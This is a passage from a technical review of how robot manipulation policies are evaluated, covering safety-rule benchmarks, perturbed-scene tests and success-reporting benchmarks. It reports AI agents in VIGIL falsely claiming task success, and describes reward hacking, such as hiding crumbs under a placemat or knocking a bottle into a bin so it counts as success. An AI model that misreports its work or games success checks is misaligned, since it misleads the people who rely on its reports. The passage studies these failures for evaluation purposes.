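| Slips of a held object | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

π0.5 had four times as much jerk as ACT, but that doesn't make it four times as rough. The differences between the two policies in collisions and slips are within the margins of error. Humans had as much jerk as π0.5 and hardly ever dropped anything. Wang and colleagues attribute the human figure to the small corrections people make when they control a robot remotely. People also finished the task in about a fifth of the time, which would raise their jerk too.

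The jerk averages include failed rollouts, since even policies that never succeeded have jerk values. A robot that gets stuck and barely moves until the time limit lowers its policy's average, so part of ACT's advantage could come from how it fails.

Across the eight tasks and 13 other measures, the policy with the highest success rate on a task also had the best value in 34 of 104 comparisons. With six policies, chance alone would give about 17. Success is therefore somewhat associated with better execution, but the most successful policy was usually not the best on a given measure. The comparisons overlap, because three measures are forms of path length and two are forms of jerk.

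### Smoothness, skill and success

Researchers also use smoothness to choose which human demonstrations to train robots on. *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (Bassi, 2026) tested whether smoothness measures identify good demonstrations. One is spectral arc length, which measures how jagged the frequency spectrum of the gripper's speed is. Another is trajectory-envelope distance, which measures how far the gripper's movement departs from a smoothed version of itself.

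Bassi used a simulated task in which a robot moves a can. The table gives each measure's AUROC for separating good demonstrations from bad ones, where 50% is chance. In the first two columns, "good" means that the demonstration came from a more skilled operator. In the last, it means that the robot succeeded:

| Measure | Skill, all demonstrations | Skill, similar lengths | Success, equal lengths |
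| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spectral arc length | 95.2% | 62.8% | 45.4% |
| Trajectory-envelope distance | 55.8% | 35.9% | 37.6% |
| Jerk | 58.4% | 89.6% | 70.6% |
| Path length | 78.3% | 42.9% | 42.1% |
| Duration alone | 95.7% | 48.5% | 50.0% |

Spectral arc length distinguishes skilled from less skilled operators very well, but so does the duration of the demonstration. Among demonstrations of similar duration, spectral arc length loses most of its advantage and jerk becomes the best measure. That comparison includes only seven demonstrations by less skilled operators, but Bassi found the same reversal on a second task.

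Three of the four measures did worse than chance at distinguishing success from failure. Bassi explains this with two example trajectories. In the successful one, the robot made a large, deliberate movement to reach the can and grasp it. In the failed one, it mostly hovered and repeatedly opened and closed its gripper. The hovering trajectory stayed close to its smoothed version, so trajectory-envelope distance rated it as the better demonstration. Jerk was the exception because the hovering consisted of small, abrupt movements.

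The failures came from a scripted policy, so policies that fail in other ways could give different results. Still, the study is a good reason to compare smoothness only between episodes of similar length. It doesn't test whether smooth movement is safe, and a robot arm can move smoothly while pushing a glass off a counter.

### Safety rules with margins

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, check recorded rollouts for specific hazards. They write their safety rules in Signal Temporal Logic, the formal language that Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommended for evaluating robots. For a rule that a signal $s(t)$, such as contact force, must always stay below a limit $\tau$, the margin is

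$$\rho=\min_t\,\bigl(\tau-s(t)\bigr).$$

A negative margin means the robot broke the rule. With a limit of 200 N and forces of 120, 150 and 201 N at three steps, the differences are 80, 50 and −1 N, so the margin is −1 N.

Margins are also simple to combine. In Mensah and Kress-Gazit's tool, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, "not" reverses the sign, and "at some point" takes the largest margin over time. A rule can also be conditional, such as a limit on tilt that applies only while the robot is carrying something.

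Fan and colleagues use eight rules, which apply to simulated robot arms in scenes without people:

| The rule limits | Limit | Severe level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Force between the arm and furniture | 200 N | 400 N |
| Force between a held object and furniture | 200 N | 400 N |
| Largest force in any contact | 200 N | 400 N |
| Movement of an object that isn't part of the task | 5 mm | 10 mm |
| Tilt of a held object during transport | 15° | 30° |
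| Downward slip of a gripped object | 2 cm | 5 cm |
| Torque in the arm's joints | 87 N·m | 174 N·m |
| Contact between parts of the arm | None allowed | Any contact |

The limits were set before any policy was tested, so they don't depend on how the policies behaved. The 200 N limit, about the weight of 20 kg, comes from a standard for robots that work beside people. The torque limit comes from the robot's specifications. The limits on movement and tilt are rougher judgments, meant to separate a touch from a push and to indicate when a drink might spill.

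The same force limit applies to a wine glass and a cast-iron pan, although the glass might break at a much lower force. Other evaluators may choose different limits, such as the 140 N that Mensah and Kress-Gazit use in one of their examples.

The rules can sometimes catch a strategy that nobody foresaw. A robot that hides crumbs under a placemat has to move the placemat by more than 5 mm, so it would break the fourth rule. But a robot that lifts the placemat to clean underneath would also break the rule, which doesn't measure whether any crumbs remain.

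### When a rule applies

Some tasks require behavior that would normally break a rule, such as tilting a bottle by about 60° to put it in a wine rack. Fan and colleagues therefore label each task with the kinds of movement and objects it involves, and these labels determine which rules apply. On average, about five of the eight rules apply to a task.

A rule that is switched off stays off for the whole episode, which can hide accidents. In one LIBERO task, the robot has to turn a stove knob and put a coffee pot on the stove. The rule against moving other objects is off because the knob has to move. If the robot also pushed a bowl across the table, the rule wouldn't detect it.

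Some exemptions have no practical effect. When a robot has to open a drawer, the 200 N limit on force between arm and furniture is off because the robot must pull the handle. But another 200 N limit, on the largest force in any contact, stays on and also covers the handle.

### A severity index

A pass-or-fail rule treats a contact of 201 N and one of 500 N alike. To separate them, Fan and colleagues calculate the depth of each violation:

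$$d=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,-\rho)}{|s-\tau|}\right),$$

where $s$ is now the severe level in the table. For a contact of 201 N, the margin is −1 N and the depth is 1/200, or 0.005. For 500 N, the margin is −300 N, and 300/200 is 1.5, which the formula caps at 1.

The score for a rollout is the depth of its worst violation. If a robot makes a 201 N contact and moves a bowl 8 mm, the depths are 0.005 and 0.6, so the rollout scores 0.6. The Violation Severity Index (VSI) is the average score over all rollouts, with safe ones counting as 0.

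The index is a limited measure of harm. Any contact of 400 N or more scores 1, and so does moving an object by 10 mm or knocking it to the floor. A hundred hard contacts score the same as one. The index also mixes frequency with severity, so a policy that breaks a rule in 10% of rollouts at a depth of 1 has the same index as one that does so in 20% at a depth of 0.5. Dividing the index by the share of unsafe rollouts gives the average depth among those rollouts.

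### How often successful policies broke the rules

Fan and colleagues tested 18 policies on LIBERO, with 800 rollouts each, and nine on RoboCasa365, with 900 each. These are some of the results:

| Policy | Success rate | Unsafe rollouts | Unsafe successes, share of all rollouts | Share of successes that were unsafe | VSI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **LIBERO** | | | | | |
| VLA-Adapter | 97.6% | 18.0% | 17.0% | 17.4% | 0.104 |
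| π0.5 | 96.6% | 22.4% | 21.4% | 22.2% | 0.147 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 94.2% | 28.0% | 24.0% | 25.5% | 0.169 |
| OpenVLA-7B | 69.4% | 22.6% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 0.174 |
| **RoboCasa365** | | | | | |
| π0 | 32.4% | 55.9% | 12.3% | 38.0% | 0.318 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 47.2% | 59.3% | 26.3% | 55.8% | 0.268 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 49.9% | 37.7% | 46.0% | 0.233 |

Fifteen policies had success rates above 90% on LIBERO, and each broke at least one rule in 18–28% of its rollouts. On RoboCasa365, 38–56% of each policy's successes were unsafe.

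The fourth column can be misleading because a policy that rarely succeeds has few opportunities for unsafe success. For example, π0 has the lowest figure on RoboCasa365 but the highest severity index of the nine policies. The share of successes that were unsafe is a fairer measure.

The type of violation depended on the task. On LIBERO's Spatial suite, π0.5 succeeded in 99% of rollouts but moved an unrelated object by more than 5 mm in 23.5%. Excessive force was the most common problem on the suites with more varied or longer tasks. None of the policies exceeded the torque limit.

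Policies that succeeded more often were not much safer when they succeeded. Among five policies tested on RoboCasa365 from the same starting states, success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of successes that were unsafe stayed between 45.5% and 47.5%. On LIBERO, some policies with similar success rates have different safety figures, but each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points. That margin is small enough to distinguish VLA-Adapter from GR00T-N1.7 but too large to rank the safest few policies.

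### Do the results depend on the limits?

The obvious objection is that stricter limits produce more violations. Fan and colleagues tested this by scoring the same rollouts with different limits. The table shows the average share of successes that were unsafe:

| Limits | LIBERO | RoboCasa365 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 19.6% | 45.9% |
| Force 100 N | 37.2% | 71.1% |
| Force 500 N | 10.5% | 25.5% |
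| Object movement 50 mm | 13.1% | 45.7% |
| Tilt 30° | 18.6% | 41.2% |
| Force 500 N, movement 50 mm, tilt 30°, torque 176 N·m | 2.4% | 19.0% |

The share of successes that count as unsafe depends heavily on the limits. With the loosest set, almost no successes on LIBERO are unsafe, so most of those flagged under stricter limits involve moderate forces or small movements. On RoboCasa365, almost a fifth of successes break even the loosest limits.

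Policy rankings are more stable than the percentages. Under moderate changes, their average agreement with the original rankings was 0.84, where 1 means an identical order. But that average includes changes that had no effect, such as raising a torque limit that no policy had reached. When the force limit rose to 500 N, the safest policy lost its sole lead in all five suites. An evaluator therefore needs to justify the force limit before naming a safest policy.

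Justifying a limit can be harder than measuring the signal. Fan and colleagues also tried a ninth rule, which limits twisting forces at contacts. Applying it to 600 saved rollouts took only 1.3 seconds, but they left it out of the score because they couldn't find a well-founded limit. Saving complete trajectories lets evaluators check for a new hazard later without running the robot again.

### Are the simulated forces real?

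The simulator calculates contact forces once per time step, so the height of a brief peak depends partly on the software. This matters because most excessive forces were brief. In a typical violation, the force stayed above the limit for one control step (0.05 seconds) on LIBERO and four (0.2 seconds) on RoboCasa365. By contrast, objects the robot had pushed typically stayed out of place for more than two seconds.

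Fan and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, counting a force violation only if it lasted at least two consecutive steps. This removed 64% of the force violations on LIBERO and 30% on RoboCasa365. The 15 most successful LIBERO policies were still unsafe in 10–22% of rollouts, and 26–46% of successes on RoboCasa365 remained unsafe.

So single-step peaks don't explain the whole result. But the test can't show which peaks were errors, since a real impact can also end within a twentieth of a second. Comparing the simulated forces with measurements from a physical robot would be a better test.

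### Do some tasks require contact?

If every policy breaks a rule on the same task, the task or the rule may be at fault. For each of 58 tasks, Fan and colleagues found the policy with the smallest share of unsafe successes. On 32 tasks, at least one policy succeeded without breaking any rule. On 15 tasks, even the safest policy broke a rule in at least 20% of its successes, and on four of those tasks it did so in more than half. When robots moved an object from a drawer to a counter in RoboCasa365, every successful rollout of every policy was unsafe.

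This doesn't prove that the violations were unavoidable, because all the policies could share the same flaw. Scoring human demonstrations with the same rules would help show whether they were. In RoboEval, people who successfully turned a valve averaged 6.4 collisions with their surroundings, so some of the contacts that its software counts may be a normal part of the task.

### Are failures the bigger problem?

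Failed rollouts were unsafe more often than successful ones. In 18,000 rollouts from the two benchmarks, 58% of failures broke a rule, compared with 22% of successes. Making a policy more successful could therefore reduce the number of unsafe rollouts.

But successes far outnumbered failures, so they still accounted for 3,324 unsafe rollouts, about two thirds of the total, all of which would be absent from a failure log.

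A robot that never touches anything can also get a good safety score. Fan and colleagues checked for this and found it was rare. Most combinations of policy and suite had no safe failures without contact, and the highest share for any combination was 7.2%.

### A trial on a real arm

Fan and colleagues also tested SmolVLA, a VLA, on a low-cost physical robot arm, the SO-101. It had to pick up four packaged items and put them in a box, with ten attempts for each item. The arm had no suitable force sensors, so one of the researchers watched the videos and checked only two of the eight rules: whether the robot moved other objects and whether its grip slipped.

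Four of the 26 successful attempts were unsafe. In all four, the item slipped or fell too early but still landed in the box, and in one the robot also moved another object. Unsafe successes therefore also occur outside simulators. With so few attempts, though, the true share of successes that are unsafe in this setup could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 34%. Dropping a sealed package into a box is also a fairly mild fault.

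Running the full set of rules on a physical robot would take more equipment. The joint and gripper signals are usually available already, but most of the force measurements would need careful calibration. The signal most directly related to side effects is whether the robot has moved other objects. The robot's own sensors can't detect this, so it requires cameras or some other way to track the objects.

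*PRM-as-a-Judge* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging rollouts from video alone. A trained model estimates task progress at each moment on a scale from 0 to 1, and the method measures setbacks as the average gap between the best progress so far and the current progress. If the estimates are 0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, the only gap is 0.2 at the third step, so the average is 0.04. This average could reveal that the robot dropped a cup and picked it up again. But it reflects only progress on the assigned task, so a glass that breaks elsewhere on the counter might not affect it.

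### Training a policy to avoid violations

Fan and colleagues used their safety labels to retrain π0.5 on LIBERO's Spatial suite. The policy succeeded in 1,577 of 1,600 runs, but 202 of those successes were unsafe. They matched safe and unsafe successes from the same starting state to make 607 pairs, then applied direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better example in each pair.

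Averaged over three training runs, the share of safe rollouts rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell slightly, from 99.5% to 98.7%. The safe share in individual runs ranged from 88.5% to 94.5%. Training the policy only to imitate randomly chosen safe successes raised the safe share to just 86.0%, so the contrast with unsafe examples seems to have helped. Success labels couldn't have provided that contrast, because both rollouts in each pair succeeded.

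The result shows that a policy with a nearly perfect success rate can still have room for improvement, but the result is narrow. Almost all the unsafe successes in the training rollouts involved moving another object by more than 5 mm. In the test, two of the ten tasks accounted for 24 of the original policy's 29 unsafe successes. In both tasks, the bowl the robot had to pick up was on or beside another object.

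The test used new starting states but the same ten tasks and safety rules as the training. Wainwright and Eckersley warned against using one side-effect measure for both training and testing, because an agent can learn to satisfy the measure without learning to avoid side effects in general. Testing the retrained policy in new scenes would be especially useful on LIBERO, where policies may rely on memorized motions. Testing for hazards that the rules don't cover would also help.

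### Other safety monitors

As Fan and colleagues describe it, the 2026 benchmark OopsieVerse gives every object a health score from 0 to 100 and reduces it for damage from impacts, temperature changes and liquids. An episode counts as a safe success only if every object stays above 95. The scoring can treat a wine glass differently from a pan, and it covers heat and spills, which SafeVLA-Bench doesn't. However, evaluators have to add damage software to the simulator and set the damage parameters for each object by hand.

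SafeManip, like SafeVLA-Bench, checks existing RoboCasa365 tasks against rules about what must or must not happen over time. It reports only whether the robot broke each rule, so it can't distinguish a contact just over a limit from a violent one. According to Mensah and Kress-Gazit, it also relies on conditions written by hand inside a modified copy of the simulator. Their own tool instead lists the objects and signals a simulator makes available, so evaluators can write rules about any of them, though they still have to decide which rules to write.

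## Changing the scene to find out which strategy an agent uses

Evaluators often can't tell which strategy a robot used from a record of what it moved and how hard it pushed, because different strategies can produce the same motion. In one LIBERO task, the arm has to put a can of alphabet soup in a basket, and the can starts in almost the same place in every demonstration and test. A policy that reads the instruction and looks for the soup and a policy that repeats a memorized motion both reach for that place, so more rollouts of the same kind would not distinguish them.

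A third policy might ignore the instruction, recognize the scene, and look for the object it learned to pick up there. Changing the scene or the instruction can distinguish the three:

| Change | Follows the instruction | Looks for the object from training | Repeats the motion from training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move the soup | Reaches for the soup | Reaches for the soup | Reaches for the old place |
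| Ask for the butter | Reaches for the butter | Reaches for the soup | Reaches for the soup |
| Swap the soup and the butter, and ask for the butter | Reaches for the butter | Reaches for the soup | Reaches for the butter |

Each change separates only one strategy from the other two, so an evaluator needs at least two changes to distinguish all three. In the last row, a policy that repeats its old motion succeeds because the butter is now where the soup was.

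The approach also works for detecting reward hacking and other unintended strategies. For example, an evaluator who suspects that a robot hides crumbs under a placemat can remove the placemat.

### Moved objects and new tasks in LIBERO-PRO

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies five kinds of change to LIBERO's tasks. It restyles the objects, moves them, rewords the instruction, assigns a new task in the same scene, or changes the surroundings. Models that had succeeded more than 90% of the time on the original tasks collapsed under some of these changes. The table shows leaderboard results, averaged over LIBERO's four ten-task suites, from *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026):

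| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restyled objects | 93% | 91% | 96% |
| Reworded instruction | 97% | 91% | 96% |
| New surroundings | 68% | 39% | 53% |
| Moved objects | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| New task | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Restyling the objects or rewording the instruction leaves the old motion correct, so high scores on those tests don't show that a policy recognizes objects or understands language. Moving the objects or assigning a new task usually makes the old motion wrong. The benchmark's overall average combines both kinds of change, so OpenVLA averages 52% even though it never completes a new task or a task with moved objects.

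Zhou and colleagues also watched what the arm did. One task was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm still made its grasping motion where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm still picked up the salad dressing.

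### Changed cameras and replaced goals in LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers seven kinds of change, several of which affect what the robot sees rather than what it has to do. These are the success rates of three of the ten models in the study:

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
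| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

Rewording the instruction lowered success by 25 points on average, the second-smallest effect. Fei and colleagues suspected that the models were ignoring the instruction rather than coping well with new wording. When they left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on the Object suite hardly changed.

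They then kept the scene but changed the goal in both the instruction and the success predicate, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero. In nearly all the rollouts they examined, the models still carried out the original task. For example, one model picked up the alphabet soup when instructed to pick up the butter.

### Falling scores and unchanged motions

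A success rate near zero shows that a policy can't do the changed task, but not why. The arm might have reached for the right object and failed to grasp it, or it might have stopped moving. If the arm's motion is unchanged, whatever the researchers changed had little influence on the policy's actions. For example, if the arm still picks up the soup when the instruction names the butter, poor grasping doesn't explain the failure.

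The published examples of unchanged motion come from individual rollouts, and neither study measured the distance between trajectories in the original and altered scenes. The evidence about strategy is therefore mostly anecdotal, although the success rates are precise.

Other results show that some policies do more than repeat a memorized motion. When Fei and colleagues replaced all camera images with black frames, success fell almost to zero, so the policies were not ignoring their cameras. Singh and Kanjilal moved the object that π0.5 had to pick up. The policy still succeeded in about 60% of episodes when the object was 14 cm from its usual place, too far for a fixed motion to reach. At 28 cm, it succeeded in about 10%. π0.5 therefore seems to correct its motion, but only within a limited range.

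Some altered scenes also have no correct response. If the instruction asks for a bottle of salad dressing and the scene has none, a policy that can't refuse still has to act. Reaching for the bottle's usual place shows that the policy doesn't check whether the bottle is there, but it isn't clear what a better policy would have done.

Neither suite counts collisions when the arm reaches for the wrong place, although leading policies often break safety rules on LIBERO even in familiar scenes.

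### Which instruction did the policy receive?

The results for new tasks are valid only if the policy received the new instruction, and in LIBERO-PRO it may not have. The benchmark's loading code takes the instruction from a file name, which stays the same when the task changes. *Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a task in which the policy was instructed to turn on a stove, but success required the stove to be off. A policy that followed the instruction would fail, and its score would suggest that the policy had ignored it.

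Singh and Kanjilal could not establish which instruction each leaderboard entry had used. They cite an independent test of π0.5 in which its success rate on new tasks was 4% with the old instructions and 26% with the new ones. With the new instructions, the rate ranged from 10% on the Object suite to 53% on the Spatial suite. So π0.5 still follows new instructions poorly, but the leaderboard's 1% probably exaggerates the problem.

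LIBERO-Plus had a different fault. Its software added the settings of each change, such as the camera position, to the end of the instruction. *La-JEPA* (2026) found this in 8,493 of the 10,030 altered tasks, every one outside the language category. Correcting the text raised the success rate of Fast-WAM, a policy built on a video generator, by 19.3 points, but changed the rates of policies built on vision-language models by at most 1.4 points. Part of the effect that moving the camera seemed to have on Fast-WAM therefore came from the added text. Saving the exact text and images that a policy receives would let evaluators catch both faults.

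### Results in 2026

Newer policies do much better when objects move or the task changes. The table gives averages over the four suites in LIBERO-PRO. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) used 100 episodes for each combination of suite and change, and the two newest policies used 500:

| Policy | Moved objects | New task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5, from the leaderboard | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| Video Prediction Policy 2 | 42.3% | 47.8% |
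| RageVLA, larger version | 59.8% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained to control robots | 57.5% | 57.4% |

The last row comes from *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a general-purpose reasoning model by trial and error, without demonstrations. The model reasons in text before each movement. On the original LIBERO tasks, it succeeded in 74.4% of episodes, compared with 96.9% for π0.5. Over four of LIBERO-PRO's five kinds of change, the ranking reversed, with 62.1% for the reasoning model and 53.3% for π0.5, although the doubt about instructions applies to the π0.5 figure.

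Singh and Kanjilal also describe ASPIRE, in which a language model writes and debugs a separate program for each task. With its strongest language model, ASPIRE almost always succeeds when objects are moved or the task is new, but it uses its own test layouts and additional depth data.

On LIBERO-Plus, the best of the original models scored 69.6% in 2025. *Flex-π* (2026) reports 88.6% with corrected instructions, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8%, about two points above π0.5. Fei and colleagues removed altered tasks that all or most of their test models could solve, so these figures don't estimate how often a policy would succeed after a random change.

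A higher score doesn't show how a policy succeeds. RageVLA can be tested more directly because one part of it locates the objects and passes a list of their positions to the part that chooses actions. Singh and Kanjilal shuffled the positions in this list but left the camera images unchanged. On LIBERO's original Object scenes, success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, whereas a policy that only repeated motions from training would have been unaffected.

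When the researchers removed the list instead of shuffling it, however, success stayed at 96.5%, so the policy did not depend on the list alone. They concluded that the arm follows the positions in the list, but they reported only success rates. Recording whether the gripper went to the false positions would test that conclusion.

### An empty gripper on its way to the plate

Ordinary successes also can't show whether a policy checks its own progress. A policy that confirms it has grasped the bowl before moving on will behave the same as one that simply starts its next movement, unless a grasp fails.

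*LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains a case of this kind. An arm tried to pick up a black bowl and missed, then moved its empty gripper along the path to the plate. That movement made sense only if the grasp had worked. This is one illustrative rollout, and the study doesn't report how often this happened.

The benchmark has 2,178 scenarios, all built from six policies' failures on LIBERO tasks. A policy starts from the failed state and has to complete the original task. The scenarios have four levels of difficulty. At the first, the robot only needs to try again. At the second, it must adapt its grasp, for example because a carton has tipped over. At the third, it has to restore the object's position first. At the fourth, it has to clear away something else that is now in the way.

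OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 94.5–98.4% of episodes on the standard suites and 16–33% on the recovery scenarios. Its recovery rate fell from 39–57% at the first level to 0–9% at the fourth. Some recoveries require skills that the policy may never have learned, so these figures don't show that it failed to detect its mistakes. For example, a policy kept approaching a tipped juice carton with a grasp suited to an upright one. It may have failed to detect the change, or detected it but never learned another grasp.

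### Finishing a task without reporting it

An agent can also complete a task without recognizing that it has. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents VIGIL, a benchmark that measures this by requiring the agent to report at the end of each episode. VIGIL has 1,000 episodes in simulated houses, with tasks such as finding an object, checking whether a lamp is on, and moving things. The agents are general-purpose AI models that receive only first-person images, with no confirmation that an action worked.

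VIGIL gives two scores. World-state completion, $W$, is the share of episodes that end with the task done. Benchmark success, $B$, also requires a correct report. These are some of the results:

| Model | $W$ | $B$ | Main reporting fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | False report in 24.6% of episodes |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | False report in 37.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | No report in 66.1% |
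| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | False report in 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | False report in 69.9% |

Doubao and InternVL completed almost the same share of tasks, but their benchmark success differed by 19.7 points. InternVL reached the goal in 399 episodes, but in 201 of them it never made a report and mostly kept moving around the house.

An ordinary success rate would merge three kinds of failure: never doing the task, doing it but not stopping, and falsely claiming to have done it. The last is the most worrying in a robot that people rely on. In 65–88% of false claims of success, depending on the model, the agent had made no progress. VIGIL can't show whether the agent misjudged the situation or reported success as a default way to end the episode.

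The gap between $W$ and $B$ can be misleading by itself. Claude Sonnet 4 has a gap of only 4.1 points because it reports success so often that it rarely misses a real one. *EmbodiExp* (2026), a later study that uses VIGIL's tasks, gives only $W$ and so leaves out how the agents report success.

Chen, Fang and colleagues also changed what the agents could observe by adding signals for "too far away" and "path blocked". Gemini, whose main difficulty had been reaching the goal, gained 13.0 points in benchmark success, almost as much as in completion rate. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but it more often made no report at all, and its benchmark success rose by only 0.9 points. A single test under the original conditions would not have shown that the two models needed different improvements.

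### Comparing behavior in paired scenes

In *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents* (2023), Yang, Majumdar and Lee altered the instructions given to navigation agents to test one skill at a time, such as stopping, turning, or moving toward a named object or room. They measured how the probabilities of the agents' next actions changed, not just whether the agents succeeded. The agents could follow simple references to objects, but biases from training still affected their choices.

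An evaluator can apply the same idea to robots by pairing each original scene with an altered one:

1. Choose a change for which the possible strategies predict different behavior, and write down the predictions before testing.
2. Check that the robot can still do the altered task. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026), for example, limits its changes so that the object stays visible and within reach.
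3. Save the starting states and run the policy many times from each. Matching random seeds is not enough, because Chen, Zhou and colleagues found that RoboCasa can generate different scenes from the same seed.
4. Measure the difference in behavior between the two scenes, and compare it with the difference between two batches from the original scene.
5. Repeat the test with a change that should not matter, such as a new wall color.

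Suppose the original instruction asks for the soup, the altered one asks for the butter, and an evaluator records which object the gripper touches first in 50 rollouts. Two policies behave identically in the original scene:

| First object touched | Original scene, both policies | Policy 1, altered | Policy 2, altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soup | 48 | 45 | 2 |
| Butter | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither | 2 | 2 | 45 |

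If touching the right object always leads to success, both policies' success rates fall from 96% to 6%. But the total variation distance between the original and altered behavior is 0.06 for policy 1 and 0.92 for policy 2. Two batches from the original scene would differ by about 0.03 on average, so policy 1 has hardly changed its behavior and keeps reaching for the soup. Policy 2 responds to the new instruction but usually doesn't reach anything.

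When only the instruction changes, the evaluator can also compare actions directly. The policy receives the same saved history $h$ with the old instruction $L$ and the new instruction $L'$, and the evaluator calculates

$$\mathrm{TV}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid L,h),\ \pi(\cdot\mid L',h)\bigr).$$

For a robot arm with continuous actions, it is easier to sample many actions under each instruction and measure the Wasserstein distance between the two sets. The comparison has to be made when the two tasks require different actions, because at the start of an episode the arm may need to move forward for both.

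When the object has been moved, a simple measure is how far the gripper's first grasping point moves, which works even if the grasp fails. If the object moves 20 cm and the grasping point moves 20 cm in the same direction, the policy is following the object. If the grasping point stays where it was, the policy is repeating its old motion.

Testing several sizes of change shows where behavior starts to break down. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a GR00T policy's success fell from 63% to 46% and then 29% as the camera moved farther. But with distractor objects, its success rose from 72% at the mildest level to 81.5% at the strongest, so a change that its designers consider stronger is not always harder for the policy.

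### When altered scenes mislead

Some altered scenes are impossible. In LIBERO-PRO's largest displacements, Singh and Kanjilal found objects beyond the arm's reach and baskets that had moved off the table. A 35 cm shift in one direction made half of the episodes unsolvable. Excluding the unsolvable episodes raised the success rate of RageVLA's smaller version from 44.5% to 83%. Chen, Zhou and colleagues found scenes in which objects fell from midair and bounced off the table, because the software had changed the room without updating the objects' positions.

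Other scenes are possible but so strange that the agent's behavior in them may be weak evidence of how it normally behaves. A policy that fails with black camera images might depend on what it sees, or the black images might put its network into a state that never occurred in training. A less extreme change, such as moving one object by a few centimeters, gives clearer evidence.

A policy can also have the right strategy but lack the skill to carry it out. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of their policy on LIBERO-PRO's Goal suite with the objects moved. The two versions succeeded in 23% and 10% of episodes, compared with 38% for π0.5. According to Xu and colleagues, their policy usually followed the instruction correctly but sometimes failed to avoid obstacles. If that account is right, ranking the policies by success rate would give the wrong order for instruction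 following. The paper doesn't report how many failures came from not following the instruction and how many from not avoiding obstacles.

The hardest problem is choosing which changes to make. Singh and Kanjilal trained RageVLA on scenes with rearranged objects but did not vary the objects' appearance. On LIBERO's ten longer tasks, the smaller version of RageVLA succeeded in 51% of episodes with moved objects, compared with 8% for π0.5. When the objects' appearance changed instead, it succeeded in 45%, compared with 92% for π0.5. A test that only moved objects would have missed this weakness. Changes can also interact. Fei and colleagues found that combining two changes lowered success more than their separate effects would predict.

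Unexpectedly good results can suggest which tasks to examine. Chen, Zhou and colleagues looked at tasks in which a faster approximation of a policy scored higher than the policy itself. One task on RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots, was to pick up a bottle and drop it in a bin. In one of the faster version's successes, the arm knocked the bottle off the table without ever grasping it, and the bottle rolled into the region that the software counted as the bin. When the researchers required the gripper to be above the bin shortly before the bottle fell, the faster version's success rate dropped from 28% to 22%, while the original policy's stayed at 24%.
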